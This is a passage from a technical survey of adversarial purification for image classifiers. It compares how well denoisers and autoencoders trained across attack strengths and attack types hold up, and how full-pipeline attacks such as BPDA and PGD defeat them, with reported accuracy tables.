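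### From random noise to attacks

All these results concern random noise. Gnansambandam and Chan suggest their idea is likely to apply to adversarial training of classifiers, but did not test it. The updates would look the same for a purifier, with ε in place of σ, but it is hard to choose what R should measure.

Pixel error would probably be a bad measure for the cap. A specialist for very weak attacks may leave the image almost unchanged, as the first heads of Huang and colleagues seem to have done. A purifier that must stay within 0.4 decibels of such a specialist would also have to change the image very little, leaving the attack in place. The cap would then prevent the heavy smoothing that worked best against these attacks.

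The defender could measure the classifier's loss instead. However, the convergence proof also requires the loss to be convex in the purifier's output, and a loss computed through a neural classifier generally isn't. The specialists may also be the wrong standard. Training at the test strength doesn't always give the best accuracy, so r(ε) would have to come from the best purifier found, however it was trained.

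An attacker, unlike noise, chooses the strength deliberately. Keeping the gap to the specialist equal across strengths doesn't protect against this, because at a very high ε every purifier may fail, including the specialist. The gap is then small even though accuracy is near zero, and an attacker who doesn't mind visible changes would choose that strength. The defender therefore needs a realistic upper limit on ε, and may prefer to minimise the worst loss within that limit instead of the worst gap.

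### Purifiers trained on several attacks

Defenders often vary the type of attack and its strength together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) trained a variational autoencoder as a purifier. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and its decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution into an image.

The training set contained twelve attacked copies of each image, plus the clean original. Four copies came from FGSM and four from a version of FGSM that takes a small random step first, both with ε = 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The last four came from the Carlini–Wagner attack. It has no fixed ε, so these copies were made with different learning rates, which control the size of the steps in the attack's search.

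The table shows accuracies averaged over the three attacks and several classifiers. CelebA is a set of face photographs, which the classifiers sorted into men and women.

| Dataset | No attack, no purifier | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, with Defense-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.1% | 10.3% | 79.2% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% |

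Retraining the classifier on the purifier's outputs raised accuracy further, to 48.8% on CIFAR-10. Both FGSM attacks in these tests used ε = 0.3, which is in the middle of the training range. The results show that one purifier can handle several attacks at a strength it was trained on, but they don't show how it performs at strengths it wasn't trained on. An ε of 0.3 is also far above the usual attack strength for CIFAR-10.

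Li and Ji then left one attack out of training at a time. These are average accuracies on Fashion-MNIST over four classifiers, all retrained on purified images:

| Test attack | Purifier trained on all three attacks | Purifier trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| FGSM with a random step | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 83.6% | 38.3% |

The first two attacks are so similar that leaving one out is a weak test. Leaving Carlini–Wagner examples out of training cut accuracy on that attack by more than half, even though the purifier had been trained on both FGSM attacks at four strengths. Training on several strengths of one family of attacks did not protect against another family. When Li and Ji added examples from DeepFool, which is similar to Carlini–Wagner, accuracy on the Carlini–Wagner attack rose to 81.7%.

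Still, the type of attack may not fully explain the failure. Li and Ji do not give the size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, which may have differed from the FGSM ones in size as well as pattern. DeepFool could have helped by supplying the missing pattern, size or both.

*Ensemble Noise Simulation to Handle Uncertainty about Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2020) partly controlled for perturbation size. Its algorithm runs every listed attack against every listed network on the whole training set, then trains a denoising autoencoder on a shuffled mix of the attacked and clean images. The attacks were Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and a version of FGSM whose perturbations have a fixed ℓ2 length.

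They adjusted the attacks so that the changes were about equally visible. On MNIST, the changes made by the FGSM version had an ℓ2 length of 2.5 when the gradients came from a fully connected network and 1.5 when they came from a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, the length was 1.7. The training set therefore contained a variety of attacks and source networks, but only one strength of the FGSM version for each kind of source network.

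Mahfuz and colleagues compared the ensemble-trained purifier with purifiers that had not trained on the attacker's method or kind of network. The ensemble-trained purifier usually improved accuracy more. The researchers report the difference as a relative change, which can make small differences look large. If an ordinary purifier adds two percentage points of accuracy and the ensemble-trained one adds three, the relative increase is 50%.

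The exceptions were weak attacks. One attack on MNIST left the undefended classifier with 98.2% accuracy. Both the ordinary purifiers and the ensemble version lowered that accuracy, so a broader choice of attacks did not prevent over-correction.

Varying the source network helped more than varying the attack algorithm. Mahfuz and colleagues believe this is because they had matched the visibility of the attacks. If they are right, some of the failure attributed to unfamiliar attacks is caused by unfamiliar strength. This could help explain why the Carlini–Wagner attack was so damaging in Li and Ji's experiments, which report no such matching. However, the two studies also used different purifiers and datasets.

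A later version gives actual accuracies. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, trained a CIFAR-10 autoencoder on the same three attacks, computed on the classifier and on three variants of it. They tested it with attacks on the classifier alone:

| Attack | No purifier | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 88.6% |
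| PGD (not in training) | 39.5% | 85.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 6.3% | 87.8% |
| DeepFool | 6.3% | 87.7% |

The autoencoder handled PGD well without training on it, but the PGD attack was weak. Its perturbations had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.25, about a seventh of what an ε of 8/255 allows. On Fashion-MNIST, an autoencoder trained on the same three attacks lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 83.6%, so training on several attacks did not prevent damage to clean images. When attackers took the CIFAR-10 autoencoder into account, PGD reduced accuracy to 57% and the other two attacks reduced it to about 7%.

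Four purifiers of the same design would be enough to separate the effect of varying the attack type from the effect of varying its strength, ε. The first would train on one attack at one strength, the second on one attack at many strengths, the third on many attacks at one strength, and the fourth on many attacks at many strengths. Testing all four on familiar and unfamiliar attacks, each over a range of ε, would show how much of the benefit comes from varying the strength alone.

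## Purifiers that estimate the strength or do not depend on it

A purifier trained on many attack strengths can match purifiers trained on each strength alone only if it can infer the strength from the attacked image. Some designs try to estimate the strength and adjust the correction to it. Others try to find a single set of network weights that works at every strength.

### How much the input reveals

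The easiest case is an input that contains nothing but Gaussian noise in d values. The natural estimate of the noise level is the root-mean-square value:

σ̂ = √( (n₁² + n₂² + … + n_d²) / d )

Each squared value has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. Averaging d of them gives a relative error of about √(2/d), and taking the square root halves a small relative error. The estimate of σ therefore has a relative error of about

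1/√(2d)

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this is 1.3%. At σ = 8/255, the estimate would typically be wrong by only 0.1/255.

With real inputs, an estimator must also separate the noise from the picture. It can subtract neighbouring pixels from each other to cancel the large shapes, but grass, fur and fabric vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. If this texture leaves a remainder with a root-mean-square size of 2/255, the estimate becomes √(σ² + (2/255)²), where σ is the true noise level. For σ = 8/255 the estimate is 8.2/255, only 3% too high, but for σ = 1/255 it is 2.2/255, more than twice the true value. A perturbation of 0.001, or about 0.26/255, would raise the estimate from 2/255 to just 2.02/255, and the amount of texture varies far more than that between photographs. *Pivotal Auto-Encoder via Self-Normalizing ReLU* calls noise-level estimation an ill-posed problem, meaning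 that the image alone does not determine the noise level.

Attack strength is also hard to estimate because the root-mean-square size of a perturbation does not determine ε. An FGSM perturbation has a root-mean-square size of ε, but PGD may change many values by less. An attacker can also apply the full ε to a quarter of the pixels and leave the rest unchanged. The root-mean-square size is then ε/2, so an estimate averaged over the whole image is too low.

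### Combining a bank of specialists

One way to use an estimate is to train a separate denoiser for each strength and then select or mix their outputs. Choi, Elgendy and Chan (2017), in *Optimal Combination of Image Denoisers*, did this for random noise with a system called CsNet. It runs all K denoisers on the input and outputs a weighted average:

w₁g₁(x′) + w₂g₂(x′) + … + w_K g_K(x′)

The weights are at least zero and sum to 1, which makes this a convex combination. Its expected squared error is

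Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where Sᵢᵢ is the squared error of denoiser i and Sᵢⱼ measures how far the errors of denoisers i and j agree. CsNet chooses the weights that minimise this sum. The agreement follows from the individual errors and the distance between the two outputs:

Sᵢⱼ = ( Sᵢᵢ + Sⱼⱼ − E‖gᵢ(x′) − gⱼ(x′)‖² ) / 2

For example, suppose two denoisers have errors of 4 and 6, and the mean squared distance between their outputs is 6. Then S₁₂ is 2, the best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the combined error is 3.33, which is lower than either denoiser's error alone.

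The only unknowns are the individual errors, which can't be measured directly without the clean image. Choi and colleagues trained a network to estimate them from a 64-by-64 patch of the noisy image and the same patch after denoising. CsNet therefore estimates how well each denoiser has done, which matters more than σ for choosing between them, and never estimates σ itself.

The researchers considered a standard formula for this task, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, but its estimates varied widely between draws of the noise. The formula also assumes pure Gaussian noise, and when they clipped the noisy pixels to the permitted range, its estimates moved in the opposite direction to the true error. The trained estimator did much better. With unclipped noise, the combination was at most about 0.03 decibels worse using this estimator than using the true errors.

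Five specialist networks were trained, one each at σ = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested on 200 photographs. The table gives peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels at noise levels between the training levels. The booster is an additional network that restores detail and contrast. Each single network has 150 layers, as many as the five specialists combined.

| Test σ | Specialist just below | Specialist just above | CsNet, no booster | CsNet with booster | Single network, same five levels | Single network, levels 1–70 |
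|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.25 | 30.89 | 31.46 | 31.79 | 30.20 | 31.74 |
| 25 | 26.65 | 28.61 | 29.07 | 29.30 | 28.18 | 29.29 |
| 35 | 26.56 | 27.45 | 27.72 | 27.84 | 27.11 | 27.78 |
| 45 | 25.38 | 26.41 | 26.66 | 26.74 | 25.05 | 26.72 |

At noise levels between the five training levels, mixing the specialists without the booster gained 0.25 to 0.57 decibels over the best single specialist. At the training levels themselves, mixing gained almost nothing because one specialist already matched the noise. The specialists had not trained on the intermediate levels, but these were not new to the whole system because the error estimator had trained on noise from σ = 1 to 60.

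The single network trained on levels 1 to 70 nearly matched CsNet with its booster, so a bank of specialists has little advantage over one large network trained on every level. The network trained on only five levels did much worse at levels between those five. It scored 25.05 decibels at σ = 45 but 26.29 at σ = 50, even though the noise was stronger at 50. A purifier trained on a few widely spaced values of ε might also do worse between them, which is a reason to draw ε from a continuous range.

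Choi and colleagues tested CsNet on random noise and warn that it needs a new error estimator if the noise statistics change. Pixel error would also be a poor basis for weighting a purifier's specialists, because it would probably favour those that barely change the image. The defender would need to estimate each specialist's effect on the classifier instead. An attacker who knows the estimator could then search for a perturbation that makes an unsuitable specialist look best.

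### Telling one network the noise level

A single network can replace the bank if it receives the noise level as an input. FFDNet, a denoiser for photographs, takes the image and a map of the noise level at each location. Trained with squared error, such a network learns E[x | x′, σ], which is the output of the specialist for the σ in the map. The map can also describe noise that varies in strength across the image.

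A purifier could take a map of the attack strength ε as input, but the attacker doesn't reveal ε, so the defender would have to estimate it. Any error in the estimate would bring back the mismatch in strength. The same difficulty arises in diffusion purifiers that choose a noise level for each input.

When the noise is Gaussian, a network seems able to infer most of the information in the noise-level map from the image itself. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* compares a blind denoiser with FFDNet's published scores. At σ = 25, the blind denoiser scored 32.51 decibels on a set of 24 Kodak photographs and FFDNet scored 32.13, although FFDNet was given the true noise level. The two networks differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map. It is also weak evidence about attacks, whose strength is harder to infer.

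### AdvFilter: two decoders and a learned mix

Huang and colleagues designed their purifier, AdvFilter, to estimate the attack strength internally. They meant it to combine a denoiser they had trained only on the strongest attacks, which did best against medium-strength attacks, with one they had trained on attacks of all strengths.

A shared encoder feeds two decoders, and each decoder predicts a filtering kernel for every pixel. Decoder A trains on all twelve attack strengths, and decoder B trains only on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If K_A(x′) and K_B(x′) are their kernels and ⊗ means applying a separate kernel at each pixel, the two purified images are

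g_A(x′) = x′ ⊗ K_A(x′)

g_B(x′) = x′ ⊗ K_B(x′)

The kernels also provide the clue to the attack strength. A kernel that leaves its pixel unchanged has a largest weight of 1, while one that averages nine pixels equally has a largest weight of 1/9. Huang and colleagues observed that the kernels changed pixels very little when ε was 0.0001 and a lot when it was 0.1. They therefore record the largest kernel value at each pixel in what they call an uncertainty map:

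U(x′) at pixel p = the largest value in the kernel at p

A small convolutional network C takes the maps from both decoders and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. These weights mix the two images:

W = C( U_A(x′), U_B(x′) )

g(x′) = W ⊙ g_A(x′) + (1 − W) ⊙ g_B(x′)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoders with a pixel loss. They then freeze their weights and train C on all twelve strengths, using a loss that compares the classifier's outputs for the purified and clean images.

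The table shows ResNet50's accuracy in per cent. The single-decoder network is their earlier filtering denoiser, trained on all strengths.

| Test ε | Single decoder | Decoder A alone | Decoder B alone | AdvFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 92.8 | 93.4 | 87.5 | 92.3 |
| 0.0005 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| 0.001 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 81.7 | 76.8 |
| 0.003 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 65.8 | 29.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 11.8 |
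| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 28.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.03 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 24.7 | 26.9 |

AdvFilter raised accuracy from 48.4% to 76.8% at ε = 0.001 and lost only half a point on clean images. At ε = 0.003, it mixed decoder B's output with a worse one and reached only 29.5%, while decoder B alone reached 65.8%. Decoder B alone averaged about 49% over all thirteen test strengths, compared with 41% for AdvFilter and 34% for the single decoder.

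The mixing network probably could not distinguish these attacks from clean images. A perturbation of 0.003 is smaller than one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so ordinary texture can easily hide it. Training C on clean-looking images with very weak attacks also rewards it for favouring decoder A, which damages them less. A defender willing to lose about five points of clean accuracy would do better with decoder B alone.

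Decoder B trained on the same attack strengths as the separate strongest-only denoiser, but it scored 28.5% at ε = 0.01 and 24.7% at ε = 0.3, compared with 52.5% and 0.1% for the separate denoiser. The shared encoder had also trained on weak attacks through decoder A, which seems to have helped with the strong attacks and hurt with the medium ones.

Huang and colleagues also placed AdvFilter in front of an adversarially trained ResNet50, where adapting to the attack strength brought no benefit. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was 45.2% with AdvFilter and 45.5% with the single decoder. On clean images, accuracy with AdvFilter was about a percentage point lower.

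Unlike the denoisers for random noise, AdvFilter was tested on adversarial attacks, but Huang and colleagues computed them against the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the purifier could look for perturbations that push the mixing weights towards the wrong decoder. Even an attacker who did not know about it could defeat it by choosing ε = 0.01, where accuracy was 3.4%.

### Correcting until the input looks normal

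An autoencoder's own reconstruction error can also indicate how much to correct. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, trained an autoencoder g on images with Gaussian noise, drawing σ uniformly from zero to a maximum. For any input x, they measured

r(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖²

As with MagNet's detectors, a large r suggests an attack, in this case because the autoencoder removes part of the perturbation.

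They did not use the autoencoder's output as the purified image, since it tends to be blurred. They changed the input itself in small steps that lower r, with the gradient showing the direction:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − α ∇r(xᵢ)

If the number of steps is fixed, a higher number removes more of an attack but also erases more detail from clean images. The adaptive version therefore replaces r with

max( r(x) − μ, 0 ) / s

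where μ and s are the mean and spread of r on clean training images. An image with a normal reconstruction error stays as it is, and an attacked image changes only until its error falls to μ. The process needs no explicit estimate of ε.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. The iterative attack is a form of PGD.

| Purification | Clean | FGSM | Iterative attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
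| None | 95.4 | 53.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Autoencoder's output | 79.0 | 66.1 | 36.7 | 35.1 |
| 12 fixed steps | 87.9 | 73.0 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| 18 fixed steps | 84.3 | 77.4 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Steps until r reaches μ | 90.7 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| The same, with random noise at each step | 90.8 | 81.8 | 72.9 | 70.8 |

The adaptive rule matched the accuracy of 18 fixed steps against the iterative attack and kept six more points of accuracy on clean images, which is good evidence that it distinguishes clean images from attacked ones. The CIFAR-10 tests did not vary ε, so they do not show whether the rule handles a range of attack strengths.

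Kalaria and colleagues did report two strengths on ImageNet, labelled 5/255 and 25/255 in their table, though the text gives a standard value of 8/255. Accuracy with 15 fixed steps was 91.7% at the weaker strength and 91.4% at the stronger. The autoencoder's output without any extra steps gave 90.9% and 89.9%, so it was nearly as insensitive to strength. The test was lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if the right category was among the classifier's top ten. The researchers did not report results for the adaptive stopping rule on this dataset.

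They then designed an attack that searches for perturbations that fool the classifier while keeping r, the purifier's measure of strength, close to its normal value, so that the purifier makes little change to the image. These perturbations were concentrated around edges, where changes add little to the reconstruction error. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 50.7% with the best version of the defence, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 40.7%. The defence was weaker but still had some effect.

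### Networks without constants

Mohan and colleagues took a different approach and changed the network so that it would not depend on the noise level in the first place. Most denoising networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For any particular input, such a network computes

g(x′) = A x′ + b

where the matrix A and the vector b depend on which units are active. The vector b combines the effects of the constants that Mohan and colleagues blamed for under-correction. It stayed small within the training range and grew sharply above it, so they removed every additive constant, including those in the normalisation layers.

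The resulting bias-free network has a useful property. Multiplying a layer's input by a positive number α multiplies its weighted sums by α, and ReLU preserves this because it doesn't change which values are negative. The same holds for every layer in turn, so

g(αx′) = α g(x′)

Suppose the network has trained on noise up to σ = 10 and receives an image with σ = 90. With n as standard Gaussian noise, the property gives

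g(x + 90n) = 9 · g(x/9 + 10n)

Denoising the very noisy image is therefore equivalent to dividing it by nine, denoising it at σ = 10, and multiplying the result by nine. The division brings the noise within the training range but also reduces the picture's contrast to a ninth. Such low contrast may be unusual for a whole photograph, but photographs contain many nearly flat patches, which is probably why the network still works.

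In tests with Gaussian noise, the bias-free versions of all four architectures still worked well outside their training ranges. Mohan and colleagues also examined A, whose rows show how the network averages pixels. At higher noise levels, the averages covered larger areas but still avoided crossing edges. The network therefore adapts to the noise without separately estimating σ.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* describes a similar result for a modern network with 0.82 million parameters. After training up to σ ≈ 64, the network raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of images at σ = 200 from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels. But adding one standard layer normalisation, which rescales each input by its own statistics, destroys this ability to handle noise stronger than in training. The study trained only one network and no version with constants, so it does not measure how much removing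 them contributed to the improvement.

These results concern random noise, and the scaling argument only partly applies to attacks. Halving every pixel value turns an attack at ε = 16/255 into an attack at 8/255 on a half-contrast image. A bias-free purifier trained at 8/255 should handle it if attacks on low-contrast images have similar patterns to those on normal images. An attack at 2/255 is equivalent to one at 8/255 on an image with four times the normal contrast, and the training data will not have included such images. The scaling property also does not guarantee that g leaves a clean image unchanged. Removing the constants could therefore reduce under-correction of strong attacks without preventing over-correction of weak ones.

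A bias-free purifier has no separate strength estimate for an attacker to corrupt, but it still has to distinguish noise from structure. An attacker could shape the perturbation to resemble an edge or texture that the network preserves.

### A threshold that suits every noise level

*Pivotal Auto-Encoder via Self-Normalizing ReLU* keeps the constants but makes their best value independent of the amount of noise. It considers a sparse autoencoder, whose code z contains mostly zeros. The encoder multiplies the input by a matrix W, subtracts a threshold λ and sets negative results to zero. With non-negative codes, this is the solution that minimises

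½‖z − Wx′‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. Stronger noise requires a larger λ, so a threshold learned at one noise level is wrong at another. The new design removes the square:

‖z − Wx′‖₂ + λ‖z‖₁

The gradient of the first term now has length 1 however large the noise is. If e is the noise after multiplication by W, the theory sets the threshold to

λ = ‖e‖∞ / ‖e‖₂

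Doubling the noise doubles both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so λ stays the same. The autoencoder finds z by repeating a step of size β, starting from zero:

z ← ReLU( z − β (z − Wx′)/‖z − Wx′‖₂ − βλ )

The main theorem covers any noise of limited size, including an adversarial perturbation. If ‖e‖₂ is at most B and z* is the clean code, the error satisfies

‖z − z*‖₂ ≤ 2B + λ‖z*‖₁

This is a weak guarantee for a purifier. The theorem allows an error of more than 2B, although the code Wx′ is at most B away from the clean code without any thresholding. The second term also remains when the noise is very weak. The theorem shows that the same λ is a valid choice at every noise level, but it does not show that the output is close to the clean image.

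The practical test used photographs with Gaussian noise. Both networks trained only at σ = 15, and the scores are in decibels:

| Test σ | Noisy image | Ordinary ReLU | Self-normalising ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24.61 | 28.47 | 28.65 |
| 35 | 17.25 | 23.49 | 23.48 |
| 50 | 14.15 | 20.58 | 20.69 |
| 75 | 10.63 | 17.07 | 17.62 |
| 120 | 6.55 | 12.99 | 14.57 |

The advantage was negligible up to σ = 50 and 1.6 decibels at eight times the training noise. At σ = 50, Choi and colleagues' specialist denoiser reached 26.3 decibels, though it used a much larger network and was tested on other photographs from the same Berkeley collection. So a threshold that needs no adjustment is not enough to match a denoiser trained for the noise. The experiment also included no tests below σ = 15, where over-correction would appear.

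λ depends on the shape of the noise but not on its size. If W left the pixel values unchanged, an FGSM perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image would give λ = 1/√3072, or 0.018, because every value changes by the same amount. Gaussian noise would give about 0.07, and a change to a single value would give 1. A threshold learned from random noise may therefore be wrong for an attack, whatever its strength, and an attacker can change λ by spreading the perturbation out or concentrating it in a few places.

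## When the attacker targets purifier and classifier together

An attacker who knows about the purifier does not need an unusual attack strength. The purifier g and the classifier f are both neural networks, and running one after the other gives a longer network, f(g(x)), which has adversarial examples of its own. The chain rule gives the gradient that leads to them:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ ∇L(f(z), y), where z = g(x)

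Here J(x) is the purifier's Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how much each output value changes with each input value. A classifier-only attack leaves out J and chooses directions based on f alone, whereas a full-pipeline attack includes J and so finds directions that still affect f's output after purification.

A two-pixel example shows that this failure can occur without a strength mismatch. Suppose pixel values are measured relative to mid-grey and always average zero in clean images, as in (0.2, −0.2). The classifier computes the score 3x₁ + x₂ and chooses the label by its sign. A classifier-only FGSM attack moves both pixels by ε in the same direction, which changes the score by 4ε. The purifier subtracts the average of the two pixels from each. This restores the clean image exactly for any ε, so a strength mismatch can't arise. But the score after purification is x₁ − x₂, and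 an attacker who lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by ε changes it by 2ε. At ε = 0.25, this is enough to change the label of (0.2, −0.2).

A trained purifier has the same weakness. It learns to remove the patterns produced by attacks on the classifier alone, and it may let other patterns through or even amplify them.

### Autoencoders that fell to new attacks

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio attacked each autoencoder and its MNIST classifier as a single network. The autoencoders had removed the perturbations made against the classifiers alone, but new perturbations fooled the combined networks and were on average only 40% to 59% as large. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the combined networks were easier to fool because the autoencoders had learned nothing about the classification task. Their remedy was to train the classifier with a penalty at every layer for large changes in output caused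 by small changes in input. This raised the average size of a successful perturbation by 8% to 27%, but it changed the classifier and used no purifier.

Meng and Chen designed MagNet for an attacker who knows the classifier and that autoencoders protect it, but doesn't know the autoencoders' weights. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner showed that hiding the weights gave little protection. They trained their own autoencoders, computed adversarial examples against them, and found that these examples also fooled the defender's autoencoders. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average ℓ2 length of the perturbations was 2.25 on MNIST, compared with 1.64 for an undefended classifier, and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30. A length of 0.45 is about a quarter of the maximum ℓ2 length that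 an ε of 8/255 allows.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated APE-GAN, a purifier trained on FGSM examples, with 100% success on both datasets. They found that the attacked images' average distance from the clean images was 4.3 before purification and 5.8 afterwards, so the attack had caused the purifier to enlarge the perturbation.

HGD, the U-Net denoiser of Liao and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that this failure doesn't depend on a change of attack strength. It was trained on ImageNet attacks with ε = 4/255, and its logit-loss version kept 75.2% accuracy when attacks of that strength targeted the classifier alone. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) applied ordinary PGD at the same strength to the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could make the system output any chosen wrong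 label in 100% of cases.

Liao and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks ignored the defence. Athalye and Carlini reply that many earlier defences had already withstood such attacks, so resisting them was neither new nor useful in practice.

An autoencoder never trained on attacks does little better. In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) placed a plain convolutional autoencoder in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked the combination with PGD. Accuracy was 5.1% at ε = 5/255 and 0.6% at 10/255, compared with 2.6% and 0.2% without the autoencoder. On MNIST, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 30.6% to 71.2% at ε = 20/255, but only from 0% to 2.5% at 80/255. The CIFAR-10 benefit is too small to matter in practice, and attaching the autoencoder to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier made that classifier less robust, although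 Kim and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are inherently robust. Matsumura and colleagues' 2026 autoencoder also failed once the attack took it into account, which suggests that little has changed for purifiers trained without such attacks.

### When the gradient is no guide

HGD was easy to attack because it is differentiable and uses no randomness. Other purifiers block or scramble the gradient, and a standard attack may then fail even though adversarial examples exist. This is called gradient masking. Evaluators have two common tools for getting around it:

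- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the purifier normally but, when computing the gradient, replaces its derivative with that of a similar differentiable function, often one that returns its input unchanged.
- Averaging over randomness computes the gradient for many random draws of the purifier and uses the mean, so that the perturbation works against most draws.

Athalye and Carlini used BPDA against pixel deflection, whose random pixel replacements have no usable gradient. Accuracy again fell to 0% at ε = 4/255. The attack also made the classifier output a chosen wrong label in at least nine of ten runs for 97% of images.

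Li and colleagues used BPDA against DefenseGAN, a purifier that replaces each image with the closest one a generative network can produce. DefenseGAN's accuracy was 44.0% against PGD at ε = 0.3 on MNIST.

### Training the purifier against the whole pipeline

The obvious reply is to train the purifier on full-pipeline attacks. Adversarial training of classifiers already does this for a single network. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, write its objective with the attack strength stated explicitly. With a purifier g in front of a fixed classifier f, it becomes

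min over g of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(g(x + δ)), y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the perturbation within ε that maximises the loss of the whole pipeline. The outer minimisation adjusts the purifier to reduce that loss. This changes the ordinary training loop for a denoising autoencoder in two places. PGD attacks f(g(x + δ)), using the purifier's current weights, instead of f alone. Training then minimises L(f(g(x + δ)), y), the classifier's loss on the purified input.

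HGD's designers could compute its training attacks in advance because they generated them without the purifier. Attacks on the pipeline go out of date whenever the purifier's weights change, so the defender has to compute new ones in every round. Li and colleagues estimate that training typically takes 10 to 30 times as much computation when attacks are generated this way.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and Wang and colleagues propose a measure of how close it has come. For an attacked image x′ with loss gradient ∇, it is

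c = ε‖∇‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, ∇⟩

where ‖∇‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. On a linear estimate, c is the amount by which the attacker could still raise the loss without exceeding ε, so it is zero when the attack has converged. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 classifiers, well-converged attacks mattered late in training. Early on they could do harm, and using FGSM for the first 20 passes through the data improved the final robustness. The search became more thorough as training went on, but ε stayed at 8/255.

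### How well the trained purifiers resisted

Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional autoencoder for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and a U-Net for CIFAR-10, using the training loop above plus a penalty for changing clean CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked each pipeline on 1,000 test images. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset and attack | No defence | HGD | Adversarially trained purifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
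|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 99.6 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 41.1 | 57.1 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| MNIST, PGD | 1.6 | 1.3 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 89.2 | 83.3 | 63.5 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 22.6 | 18.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10.4 | 9.7 | 43.6 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

(FGSM on CIFAR-10 used ε = 8/255. The paper prints 1/255 for PGD, probably by mistake, since 48.2% is close to what Mądry and colleagues measured for adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255.)

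Training on full-pipeline attacks raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from HGD's 1.3% to 94.8%. On CIFAR-10, the purifier also resisted PGD, but clean accuracy fell by almost 26 points. Accuracy there was about 63% under classifier-only attacks, nearly the same as on clean images, so testing with those attacks alone would have suggested that the lower clean accuracy was almost the purifier's only flaw.

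In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) trained one U-Net to protect three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once, periodically switching at random between them during training. Both training and testing used PGD at ε = 8/255, and the test attack made ten attempts from random starting points. The table compares the shared purifier with adversarial training of each classifier:

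| Classifier | Trained classifier: clean | Trained classifier: PGD | Shared purifier: clean | Shared purifier: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.5% | 45.9% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.0% | 39.7% | 78.2% | 42.9% |
| Small convolutional network | 69.5% | 36.4% | 79.6% | 45.2% |

The purifier matched adversarial training on the strongest classifier and beat it on the other two. Part of that advantage may come from the U-Net's extra layers, which give a small classifier more capacity. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) also applies adversarial training to preprocessing defences, to resist attackers who have full access.

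### Protecting a classifier that was absent from training

Li and colleagues moved their MNIST autoencoder to four other classifiers without retraining it and attacked each new combination with PGD at ε = 0.3. Accuracy was between 88.2% and 90.9% with three convolutional classifiers but 71.8% with a fully connected one. When they trained the autoencoder on three convolutional classifiers instead of one, accuracy with the fully connected classifier rose to 85.4%.

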